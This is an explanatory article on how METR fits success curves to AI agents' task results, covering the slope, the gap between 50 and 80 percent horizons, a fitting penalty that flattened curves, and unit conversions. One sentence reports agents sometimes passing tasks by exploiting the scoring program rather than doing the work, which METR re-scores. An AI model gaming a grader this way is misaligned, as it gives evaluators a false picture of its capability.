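# The slope of AI agents' success curves and what it says about consistency

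## The success curve, its slope and the horizons read from it

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and see the results, step by step, until it submits an answer. To find the horizon, researchers give the agent a large set of tasks, time skilled people on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the people needed. The agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent. The curve's slope describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve may fall steeply around the horizon or gradually across a wide range of task lengths, but a gradual fall does not by itself show that the agent is erratic.

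The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the 50 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at just under an hour. The paper also reported the trend that made the method famous, that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

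### The tasks and the scoring

METR's first suite, TH1.0, has 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each.

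For example, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, because the person has to infer the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold, by writing custom code for graphics processors.

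In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1) and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* even this suite was nearly saturated, since the strongest agents failed too few tasks to show where their limits were. Its successor, TH2, arrived in November 2026 with METR's newest measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some of the new work has to be judged by people. For instance, METR's staff reviewed AI evaluations designed by models and found none of the designs useful.

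In TH1.0 and TH1.1, a program scores the tasks. Many tasks are pass or fail only. Others yield a score between 0 and 1, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way through a research problem but misses the threshold is therefore recorded as failing, just like one that gives up at once.

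METR runs each agent several times on every task, about eight times in the original study and six in later ones. Reviewers then look for runs that reached a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and re-score them. METR fits the curve to the resulting list of runs, each with a score of 1 or 0 and the time the task takes a human.

### Human time

METR measures human times by hiring software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. A single very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. In a January 2026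 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25 percent higher.

The calculation leaves out failed attempts. For TH1.0, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. Kwa leaves out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The effect on the slope should be smaller. If every task were longer by the same proportion, the horizon would rise by that proportion and the slope would not change, but errors that differ from task to task can change the slope too.

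Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts for a typical TH1.1 task, but METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate of how long a person would take. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have a measured time, so the long-task end of any TH1.1 curve depends mostly on estimates.

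The people doing the timed work are also new to the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project may need far less time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a small set of METR's own software issues.

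### The curve

METR fits a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped function for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(success) is the agent's probability of passing a task in a single run, and t is the time the task takes a human. Each agent has its own h and β, which are fitted to its record of passes and fails.

The first of them, h, is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1, and any power of 1 is 1, so the formula gives one half.

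The slope, β, is easiest to understand through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A little rearranging turns the formula into odds of (h/t)^β. Doubling the human time therefore divides the odds by 2^β, wherever on the curve one starts. With β equal to 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds. A larger β makes them fall faster and a smaller β makes them fall more slowly. In logarithms, the log-odds drop by β for each unit of the natural logarithm of t, or by β × 0.693 for each doubling. (Anyone comparing published slopes should check the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, so a slope in their formula is 0.693 times the natural-log figure for the same curve.)

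Suppose two agents both have a 50 percent horizon of one hour, but one has a slope of 1.5 and the other 0.5. On a 15-minute task, t/h is one quarter. For the steep curve, one quarter to the power 1.5 is 0.125, so the success rate is 1/1.125, or 89 percent. For the shallow curve, one quarter to the power 0.5 is 0.5, so the success rate is 1/1.5, or 67 percent. The table's remaining entries, for one-hour and four-hour tasks, are calculated the same way.

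| Human time | Steep curve (β = 1.5) | Shallow curve (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 11% | 33% |

The agent with the shallow curve fails a third of the 15-minute runs, a high rate for an agent with a one-hour horizon, but it passes a third of the four-hour runs, three times as many as the other agent. For a fixed h, a shallower slope means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones, so it isn't a defect in itself, and which agent is preferable depends on the work.

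### Horizons at other thresholds

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at any success rate q, not only 50 percent, as the human time at which the success curve equals q. For the two agents in the table, the 80 percent horizon is about 24 minutes on the steep curve and under four minutes on the shallow one.

The horizon gap is the 50 percent horizon divided by the 80 percent horizon. It depends only on β, and is about 2.5 for the steep curve and 16 for the shallow one. Real agents have tended to fall between those two figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of around 15 minutes, a gap of about four. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a gap of about five and a half. Its horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

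METR reads the 80 percent horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, rather than separately measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. The curve has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa points out that an agent's 80 percent horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can cross 80 percent at a shorter task length even if the agent does as well on short tasks as before. Kwa calls the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought" in the original work and would prefer a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one.

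The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. A more common misreading of the horizon is that the agent can work alone for two hours. The agent's working time doesn't enter the calculation, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks in a row doesn't give an agent a long horizon either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

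A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.

### From slope to consistency

Kwa and colleagues think the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons suggests that even models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". This is plainly right if it means that an agent given one attempt at a randomly chosen task of moderate length has a substantial chance of failing, as the curve shows.

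But "reliably" can also suggest something stronger, that the agent is erratic and might pass a task today and fail the same task tomorrow. On this reading, a shallow slope is a sign of erratic performance, and an agent with a steeper slope is more consistent. That claim needs testing. Consistency here means agreement between repeated runs of one agent on the same task, so an agent is perfectly consistent on a task if it passes all six runs or fails all six.

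The problem is that the slope comes from comparing different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the success curve at a given human time as the average success rate over all tasks of that length in some population of tasks. Very different sets of success rates on individual tasks can produce the same average of 67 percent.

Suppose two agents that both follow the shallow curve attempt the same 30 tasks, each 15 minutes long, six times. The first agent passes 20 of the tasks every time and fails the other ten every time. The second passes every task in four of its six runs. Each agent has passed 120 of 180 runs. If the same pattern holds at every other task length, the two agents have the same h, the same β and the same horizon gap, even though the first agent's result is perfectly predictable on any task it has tried before and the second's varies from run to run. The fit can't distinguish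 them because it uses only the outcome of each run and the task's human time. Swapping a pass and a fail between two tasks of equal length and equal weight wouldn't change the fitted curve.

The first agent's results differ because tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for the agent. Kwa and colleagues note that the difficulty of such tasks also varies widely for real models. Real agents probably show some of both patterns, as METR says GPT-5 does on tasks near its horizon. Telling the patterns apart requires results from repeated runs of each task.

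## Fitting the slope to an agent's results

An agent's slope is an estimate, and it can partly reflect the fitting method rather than the agent. For about a year, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made the curves behind all its published horizons too shallow. Alexander Barry describes the mistake and the procedure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. METR used the procedure for both TH1.0 and TH1.1.

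### From runs to a curve

The fit uses one agent's runs, each recorded as a pass or a fail. Runs that ended early for reasons unrelated to the agent have to be dropped first. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and left out every run flagged with a fatal error. Averaging the remaining passes and fails on each task gives the agent's success rate for that task, so a task attempted eight times counts the same as one attempted four times.

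The next step is to take the logarithm of each task's human time. METR also groups similar tasks into families, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent's results within a family tend to be correlated, so 16 crossword tasks are much less informative than 16 unrelated tasks. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task that is alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts four times as much as the single task instead of 16 times. This is a compromise between counting all tasks equally and counting all families equally, and Nguyen and Fithian describe it as a heuristic. Barry found that removing the weights changes the horizons by less than 10 percent.

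With the weights in place, a computer searches for the h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. In practice it maximises the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tasks:

Σ w × [S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

Here w is the task's weight, S is the agent's success rate on it, and p is the success rate that the curve predicts for a task of that length. Because of the logarithms, confident mistakes lower the sum much more than cautious ones. If an agent fails a task every time, predicting 60 percent success lowers the sum by 0.9, and predicting 99 percent lowers it by 4.6. METR fits each agent separately, so one agent's results don't affect another's slope.

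The formula treats every run as an independent draw from the curve. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the fitted curves can still be right. Because the runs aren't independent, the textbook margin of error would be too narrow, so METR uses a bootstrap instead. Kwa and colleagues refitted the curves to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. For each version, the program draws task families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. The bootstrap interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the refitted slopes.

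Starting with the families shows how much the slope might change with a different set of tasks. Resampling only the runs would show how much it might change if the agent attempted the same tasks again, which is usually a much smaller source of error. The program must also recompute the weights for each resampled version, because the family sizes change. This step is easy to overlook. Kwa and colleagues gave agents several software issues as a realistic test, and one was a complaint that METR's own bootstrap did not reweight the runs.

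Even the full bootstrap treats human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that including their uncertainty widens the intervals for horizons by 14 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts six tasks, six times each. Each task comes from a different family, so every weight is 1. The pass counts below are invented, and the last column gives the curve that fits them best.

| Human time | Passes | Success rate | Fitted curve |
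|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 of 6 | 100% | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 5 of 6 | 83% | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 of 6 | 67% | 66% |
| 64 minutes | 2 of 6 | 33% | 34% |
| 256 minutes | 1 of 6 | 17% | 11% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 of 6 | 0% | 3% |

The log-likelihood is highest when h is 32 minutes and β is 0.99. The value of h is predictable because the results are symmetrical and 32 is midway between 16 and 64 on a logarithmic scale. With these values, the 80 percent horizon is just under eight minutes.

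Thirty-six runs are too few to estimate that slope precisely. The observed results are only 2.8 times less probable with a slope of 1.5 than with the best-fitting slope, and 6.6 times less probable with a slope of 0.5. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7, even on the generous assumption that the runs are independent. The 80 percent horizon would be two minutes with a slope of 0.5 and 14 minutes with a slope of 1.7. METR has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its task suites are much larger, and small changes to the fitting procedure can change the slope considerably.

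### The penalty that flattened every curve

Until March 2026, METR's program did not maximise the log-likelihood alone. It maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The extra term is a form of regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to stop a fit from running to extreme values when data are thin. The usual kind pulls coefficients towards zero. But a slope of zero would mean that an agent does as well on tasks of 20 hours as on tasks of one second, and nobody had a reason to pull the estimates in that direction.

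The penalty flattens every curve. The log-likelihood peaks at the best-fitting slope, so moving the slope slightly towards zero barely lowers it. The same move reduces β², and therefore the penalty, by a larger amount, so the fitted slope is always somewhat shallower than the data support. Adding a penalty of this form to the invented example lowers the slope from 0.99 to 0.90. The 50 percent horizon stays at 32 minutes, while the 80 percent horizon drops from 7.9 to 6.8 minutes.

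The 50 percent horizon does not change in the example only because it lies in the middle of the task lengths. The penalty does not apply to h, so the program can still adjust h until the curve predicts the right overall success rate. A flatter curve therefore predicts fewer passes on short tasks and more on long tasks. A strong agent's curve crosses 50 percent among the long tasks, where the predictions are higher, so its 50 percent horizon is too long. A weak agent's curve crosses among the short tasks, so its horizon is too short. The 80 percent horizon was generally too short for both strong and weak agents.

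METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, 11 days after it added Claude Opus 4.6, then its top performer. According to Barry, the correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Earlier models' 50 percent horizons changed less, but their 80 percent horizons changed more. METR left the penalty in the program but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

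Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation in 2025 and reported that the fit was not sensitive to it. They were testing the trend, the rate at which horizons double, and an error can shift individual horizons without changing the trend much. No agent was then close to the end of the suite, where the penalty later distorted the 50 percent figures most.

A slope calculated from a pair of horizons published before March 2026 will therefore be too low. METR's August 2025 horizons for GPT-5 imply a slope of about 0.81, while Zhao's fit to METR's TH1.0 data without such a penalty gives 1.11. The penalty lowers the slope, but it may not explain all of the difference because Zhao also selects runs and tasks somewhat differently.

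### A slope for each agent, or a common slope

It might make sense to pull slopes towards their average, though there is little reason to pull them towards zero. If an agent's own results leave its slope uncertain, the slopes of other agents are a reasonable guide to its likely value. Barry tried this and found that stronger pulls made the fitted curves better at predicting results they had not been fitted to. In the limit, all agents share one slope, β, while h still differs between agents.

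Barry's test leaves out one task family at a time, such as the crossword tasks. It refits an agent's curve to the remaining runs and then predicts how the agent does on the family left out. It repeats this for every family and every agent. It leaves out whole families because tasks within a family are so similar that results on some would make the rest easy to predict. Barry compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, including several with other shapes, and the common slope predicted best on both measures, squared error and likelihood.

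Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison more thoroughly in October 2026, with 26 AI models and the tasks of TH1.1. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, and the common slope did better in 11 of the 12 resulting comparisons. Two of the scores test horizons directly, by counting failures on tasks shorter than the estimated horizon and passes on longer ones. The common slope did worse only on the score for the 50 percent horizon with all tasks weighted equally. It did better on the score for the 80 percent horizon under all three weightings, even though an agent's own slope should be most useful there.

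Both analyses use METR's data, so the second confirms the first calculation more than it adds new evidence about agents. They also don't prove that all agents have the same slope. A common slope can predict better than separate slopes even when the true slopes differ, if the differences are small compared with the error in estimating each one. That seems to be the case with a suite of about 230 tasks, so when two agents' fitted slopes differ, much of the difference is probably noise.

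The choice of slope makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6. With its own slope of about 0.59, its 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon about an hour and ten minutes. With the common slope of about 0.84, the horizons are about eight hours 20 minutes and a little over an hour and a half, working back from the figures in Barry's note. The model's own slope makes it look unusually uneven, with an 80 percent horizon about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, compared with about a fifth under the common slope. The cross-validation doesn't show which slope is right for this particular model, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 0.59.

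The slope also depends on the tasks. TH1.0 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks, but in Zhao's fits 15 of 32 models have a slope above 1 on TH1.0 and only one of 20 does on TH1.1. Some of this difference may arise because the two sets of models differ, but it is still not safe to compare slopes from different suites.

A common slope gives every agent the same horizon gap, so an agent's 80 percent horizon adds no information beyond its 50 percent horizon. Fitting a common slope is a sensible way to estimate horizons, but it can't show whether one agent's success falls off faster than another's. That comparison requires separate slopes with their bootstrap intervals.

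### When only a total score exists

Many benchmarks publish only one percentage for each model, which cannot determine both h and β, so the analyst has to assume one of them. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study of nine existing benchmarks, METR fitted both by maximum likelihood where scores were available for individual tasks, or at least for easy, medium and hard subsets. Where there was only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and found the h at which the curve's average prediction over all the tasks equalled the published score. There is only one such h, because raising h always raises the predicted score. For multiple-choice questions, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

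The method works well in the middle of a benchmark's range of task lengths but badly near the ends. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks at the six lengths in the example above, and the true slope is twice the assumed one.

| Total score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 per doubling | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.6 hours |
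| 95% | 85 hours | 31 hours |

The assumption has little effect on the estimated horizon at a score of 50 percent, but nearly triples it at 95 percent. With or without the assumption, the estimate at 95 percent is far longer than the longest task, which takes 17 hours.

METR ran into the same error with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems for which it also had scores by difficulty. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so the total-score method gave OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high score, a horizon that was far too long. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models have shallower slopes than the others. The method doesn't account for this, so it made horizons appear to grow too fast. On METR's own suite, where the assumed slope is about right, the method's estimates were usually within 25 percent of the full procedure's and always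 within a factor of two.

METR also set a lower limit on the slope. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models on it had slopes below 0.25, because human time then predicts difficulty too poorly for a horizon to mean much. At a slope of 0.25, a task has to become about 47 times longer for an agent's success rate to fall from 80 to 50 percent. This rule excluded, for example, questions about videos, where the length of the video was used as a substitute for human time.

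### Two units for the same slope

The 0.6 and 0.25 in that study are slopes per doubling of human time. The study also calls them β, but they differ from the β in METR's formula, which uses natural logarithms. This is clear because METR says a slope of 0.25 changes the odds by a factor of 1.28 per doubling, which is e^0.25. In the natural-log formula, a β of 0.25 would change the odds by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19.

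METR writes its formula with natural logarithms but, as Zhao notes, runs the regression on base-2 logarithms of human time. The raw coefficient is negative because success falls as tasks get longer. To get β, one drops the minus sign and divides by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

| Slope | Per doubling | β (natural log) | Odds divided by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's lower limit for a usable benchmark | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
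| Claude Opus 4.6, own slope | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.51 |
| Common slope in Barry's note | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| METR's assumed slope for total scores | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5, fitted by Zhao | 0.77 | 1.11 | 2.16 |

After conversion to the same units, the slope METR assumed in 2025 and the common slope of 2026 are nearly equal. Without the conversion, 0.60 looks close to Opus 4.6's 0.59, which is actually much shallower.

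Mixing up the units has a large effect on the 80 percent horizon. A slope of 0.6 per doubling makes it about five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, in line with what Kwa and colleagues reported for their original suite. Putting 0.6 into the natural-log formula would make it ten times shorter. When a source gives a slope without its unit, two published horizons for the same agent are usually enough to identify the unit.

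## Calculating the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons

The slope alone determines the horizon gap, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. The slopes below are β, the natural-log figure, unless marked as per doubling.

### The formula

Write t₈₀ for the 80 percent horizon. Putting t₈₀ and 0.8 into the curve gives

0.8 = 1 / (1 + (t₈₀/h)^β)

Take the reciprocal of both sides:

1.25 = 1 + (t₈₀/h)^β

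Subtract 1:

1/4 = (t₈₀/h)^β

Raise both sides to the power 1/β:

(1/4)^(1/β) = t₈₀/h

Take reciprocals again, and the left-hand side is the horizon gap:

h/t₈₀ = 4^(1/β)

An agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 at the 80 percent horizon and 1 to 1 at the 50 percent horizon, so going from the first to the second divides the odds by four. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human divides the odds by 2^β, so the horizons are 2/β doublings apart. When β is 1, that is two doublings, and the 50 percent horizon is four times as long as the 80 percent horizon.

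| β | Slope per doubling | Doublings from the 80 to the 50 percent horizon | Horizon gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.87 | 0.60 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.77 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

The gap grows faster as the slope gets shallower. Lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises the gap from 4 to 4.7, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the gap from 10 to 16. An error in a shallow slope therefore changes the calculated gap much more than the same error in a steep one.

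It also makes confidence intervals for the gap lopsided. In the invented example with 36 runs, the best-fitting slope of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.1, and the slope's confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.7 gives an interval of 2.3 to 16 for the gap. The ends of the slope's interval can be converted directly because a higher β always means a smaller gap. Dividing the ends of the two horizons' intervals by each other would not give a valid interval, because both horizons come from the same fit and their errors are related.

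To get the slope from a published pair of horizons, turn the formula round:

β = ln(4) / ln(gap) = 1.386 / ln(gap)

This recovers the slope of the curve that produced the two horizons. It is no check on whether the curve fits the agent's results.

### Equal slopes give parallel trends

The right-hand side of the gap formula does not include the 50 percent horizon, h, so agents with the same slope have the same gap even if their horizons differ. For example, with β at 0.87, an agent with a one-hour 50 percent horizon has an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes, and an agent with an eight-hour 50 percent horizon has one of about an hour and 38 minutes. The difference in minutes is far larger for the second agent, but the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is 4.9 for both.

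Horizon charts usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, so equal ratios appear as equal distances. If every agent has the same slope, each agent's 80 percent point lies the same distance below its 50 percent point. The 50 and 80 percent trend lines are then parallel and have the same doubling time.

If slopes change over time, the lines are no longer parallel. Suppose the 50 percent horizon doubles every seven months for 28 months, growing 16-fold, while the slope of the newest agent falls from 1 to 0.6. The gap widens from a factor of 4 to a factor of 10.1, so the 80 percent horizon grows only about 6.3-fold and doubles every ten and a half months.

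METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons follow very similar trends and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. The similarity is informative when each agent has its own slope, because it means that slopes have not drifted far in one direction. A common slope would make the trends parallel by construction. The expectation about higher success rates relies on the logistic curve being accurate well above 80 percent.

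The same gap can also represent a small or large difference in difficulty, depending on how long the tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, the relation is close to linear. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

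The gap depends on where the 80 percent horizon falls, and many 80 percent horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent succeeds on roughly 80 percent of runs throughout that range, a small change in its results could move the point where its actual success rate crosses 80 percent from one end of the range to the other. The logistic curve can't go flat in the middle, so it always gives a single crossing point.

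### Where "four to six times" comes from

A common rule of thumb is that an agent's 80 percent horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. This implies a slope β between 0.77 and 1, which is quite a narrow range.

The rule fits the best-known pairs of horizons from 2025. tdo relayed METR's horizons for OpenAI's o3, which were 92 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent. Dividing 92 by 20 gives a gap of 4.6. The natural logarithm of 4.6 is 1.53, and dividing 1.386 by 1.53 gives a slope of 0.91. The same calculation gives GPT-5, with a gap of 5.5, a slope of 0.81. The horizons are METR's figures, and the gaps and slopes here and below are calculated from them unless a source is named for the slope.

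METR rounds these horizons to the minute, which makes little difference to the gap for o3 or GPT-5 but more for weaker agents. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025, has TH1.0 horizons of 32 minutes at 50 percent and 4 minutes at 80 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives a gap of 8, but the unrounded horizons could give anything from 7.0 to 9.3.

Even in 2025, the rule fit only the middle of the range. METR's TH1.0 figures include 13 models released that year, and eight of them have gaps between four and six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is slightly below that, at 3.7, using METR's revised 50 percent horizon of 56 minutes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is slightly above, at 6.4, and xAI's Grok 4 is at 7.3. Claude Opus 4.5 has the largest gap, 10.7, ahead of DeepSeek's model. Its 50 percent horizon is four hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 27 minutes.

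### Testing the band

The horizons published for o3 and GPT-5 in 2025 come from fits that still had the flattening penalty, so their gaps are too wide, though it is harder to say by how much. Zhao fit the TH1.0 data without the penalty and got slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which correspond to gaps of 3.7 and 3.5, both below the band.

Combining those slopes with Zhao's 50 percent horizons, 107 minutes for o3 and 121 for GPT-5, gives 80 percent horizons of about 29 and 35 minutes. METR's 80 percent horizons were 20 and 25 minutes. But the two procedures differ in more than the penalty, and the paper gives no interval for β.

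The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the rest of the procedure can matter. Its gap is 10.7 in METR's TH1.0 figures and 4.0 in Zhao's fit to the same suite. Zhao's 50 percent horizon for the model is two hours 12 minutes, less than half of METR's. The penalty is unlikely to explain a difference that large, because removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by at most a fifth on TH1.1.

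METR's TH1.1 figures from after the correction don't fit the band neatly either. The gaps in the last column are derived.

| Agent | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Horizon gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | probably at least 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
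| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

None of the three gaps with a definite value is between four and six, although two are close. Only a lower limit can be calculated for Mythos Preview's gap, because METR considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have almost the same 50 percent horizon, but their 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of 1.7. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon, so their fitted curves must cross. Based on the published horizons, they cross at a little over two hours of human time, where both curves predict success on about 74 percent of runs. If the separate slopes can be trusted, Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead on shorter tasks and Opus 4.6 on longer ones.

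That condition may well not hold for Opus 4.6. With the common slope from METR's March 2026 note, its gap is 5.2, inside the band. The gap also depends on a fairly small number of tasks. About 15 percent of TH1.1 is public, and METR repeated the analysis with only the private tasks. The resulting figures imply a 50 percent horizon of about 7 hours 11 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 51 minutes for Opus 4.6, which reduces its gap from 10.3 to 8.4. The model did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks, which are long, and removing those successes makes its curve steeper.

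### Pairs from different suites

Both horizons have to come from the same suite and the same fit. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had TH1.0 horizons, using new infrastructure as well as new tasks. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from two hours 17 minutes to three hours 34 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon rose from 25 to 32 minutes. The gap, expressed as a ratio, is 5.5 on the old suite and 6.7 on the new one. Dividing the new 50 percent horizon by the old 80 percent horizon would give 8.6, which is wrong for both suites.

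Zhao fitted success curves for four strong models on both suites without the penalty, which allows a cleaner comparison of the suites. The gaps below follow from the slopes of those curves.

| Agent | Gap on TH1.0 | Gap on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.8 | 5.0 |

All four models have wider gaps on TH1.1, so the shallower slopes on that suite can't be due only to a different selection of models. New tasks, new infrastructure or both must be responsible, but four models are too few to say more. Because the gap depends on both the agent and the suite, reports of it should name the suite.

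A gap for an agent in the November 2026 results also needs two TH2 horizons, and it shouldn't be combined with the TH1.1 gaps in a single series. Kinniment and colleagues have a separate appendix on time-horizon diagnostics, which should be checked before calculating a slope from two TH2 horizons. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots when a suite grows to include longer tasks, as it has with TH2.

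### Why the gaps don't make a trend

In Zhao's TH1.1 fits, the three agents with the longest 50 percent horizons also have the three widest gaps: 7.4 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 8.0 for GPT-5.2 and 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The other seven strong models have gaps between 4.0 and 5.7. This pattern may not mean that gaps are widening as agents improve.

The wide gaps for the strongest agents may instead reflect a shortage of long tasks. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few beyond these agents' 50 percent horizons, so the results do little to pin down the right-hand end of their curves. METR's March note names Opus 4.6 as the agent most affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample, with a long horizon and one of the narrowest gaps. A few noisy slopes can't establish a trend, so each gap is better treated as a single measurement.

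The four-to-six band is still a reasonable default for an agent whose slope is unknown. The median gap among Zhao's ten strong models on TH1.1 is 5.3, and the common slope gives 5.2. But the band is too narrow to use as a margin of error. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol put the model's 50 percent horizon at 11 hours 18 minutes. The band would place its 80 percent horizon between 1 hour 53 minutes and 2 hours 50 minutes, but a gap as large as Opus 4.6's would place it at 1 hour 6 minutes.

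### Horizons at 90 and 99 percent

The same algebra works for any success rate. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has odds of 9, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time has odds of 99. These numbers take the place of the 4, so the 50 percent horizon is 9^(1/β) times the 90 percent horizon and 99^(1/β) times the 99 percent horizon. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, the formula gives:

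| β | 80 percent horizon | 90 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 h | 2 h 40 min | 48 min |
| 1 | 2 h | 53 min | 4.8 min |
| 0.87 | 1 h 38 min | 38 min | 2.4 min |
| 0.77 | 1 h 19 min | 28 min | 1.2 min |
| 0.6 | 48 min | 12 min | 14 seconds |

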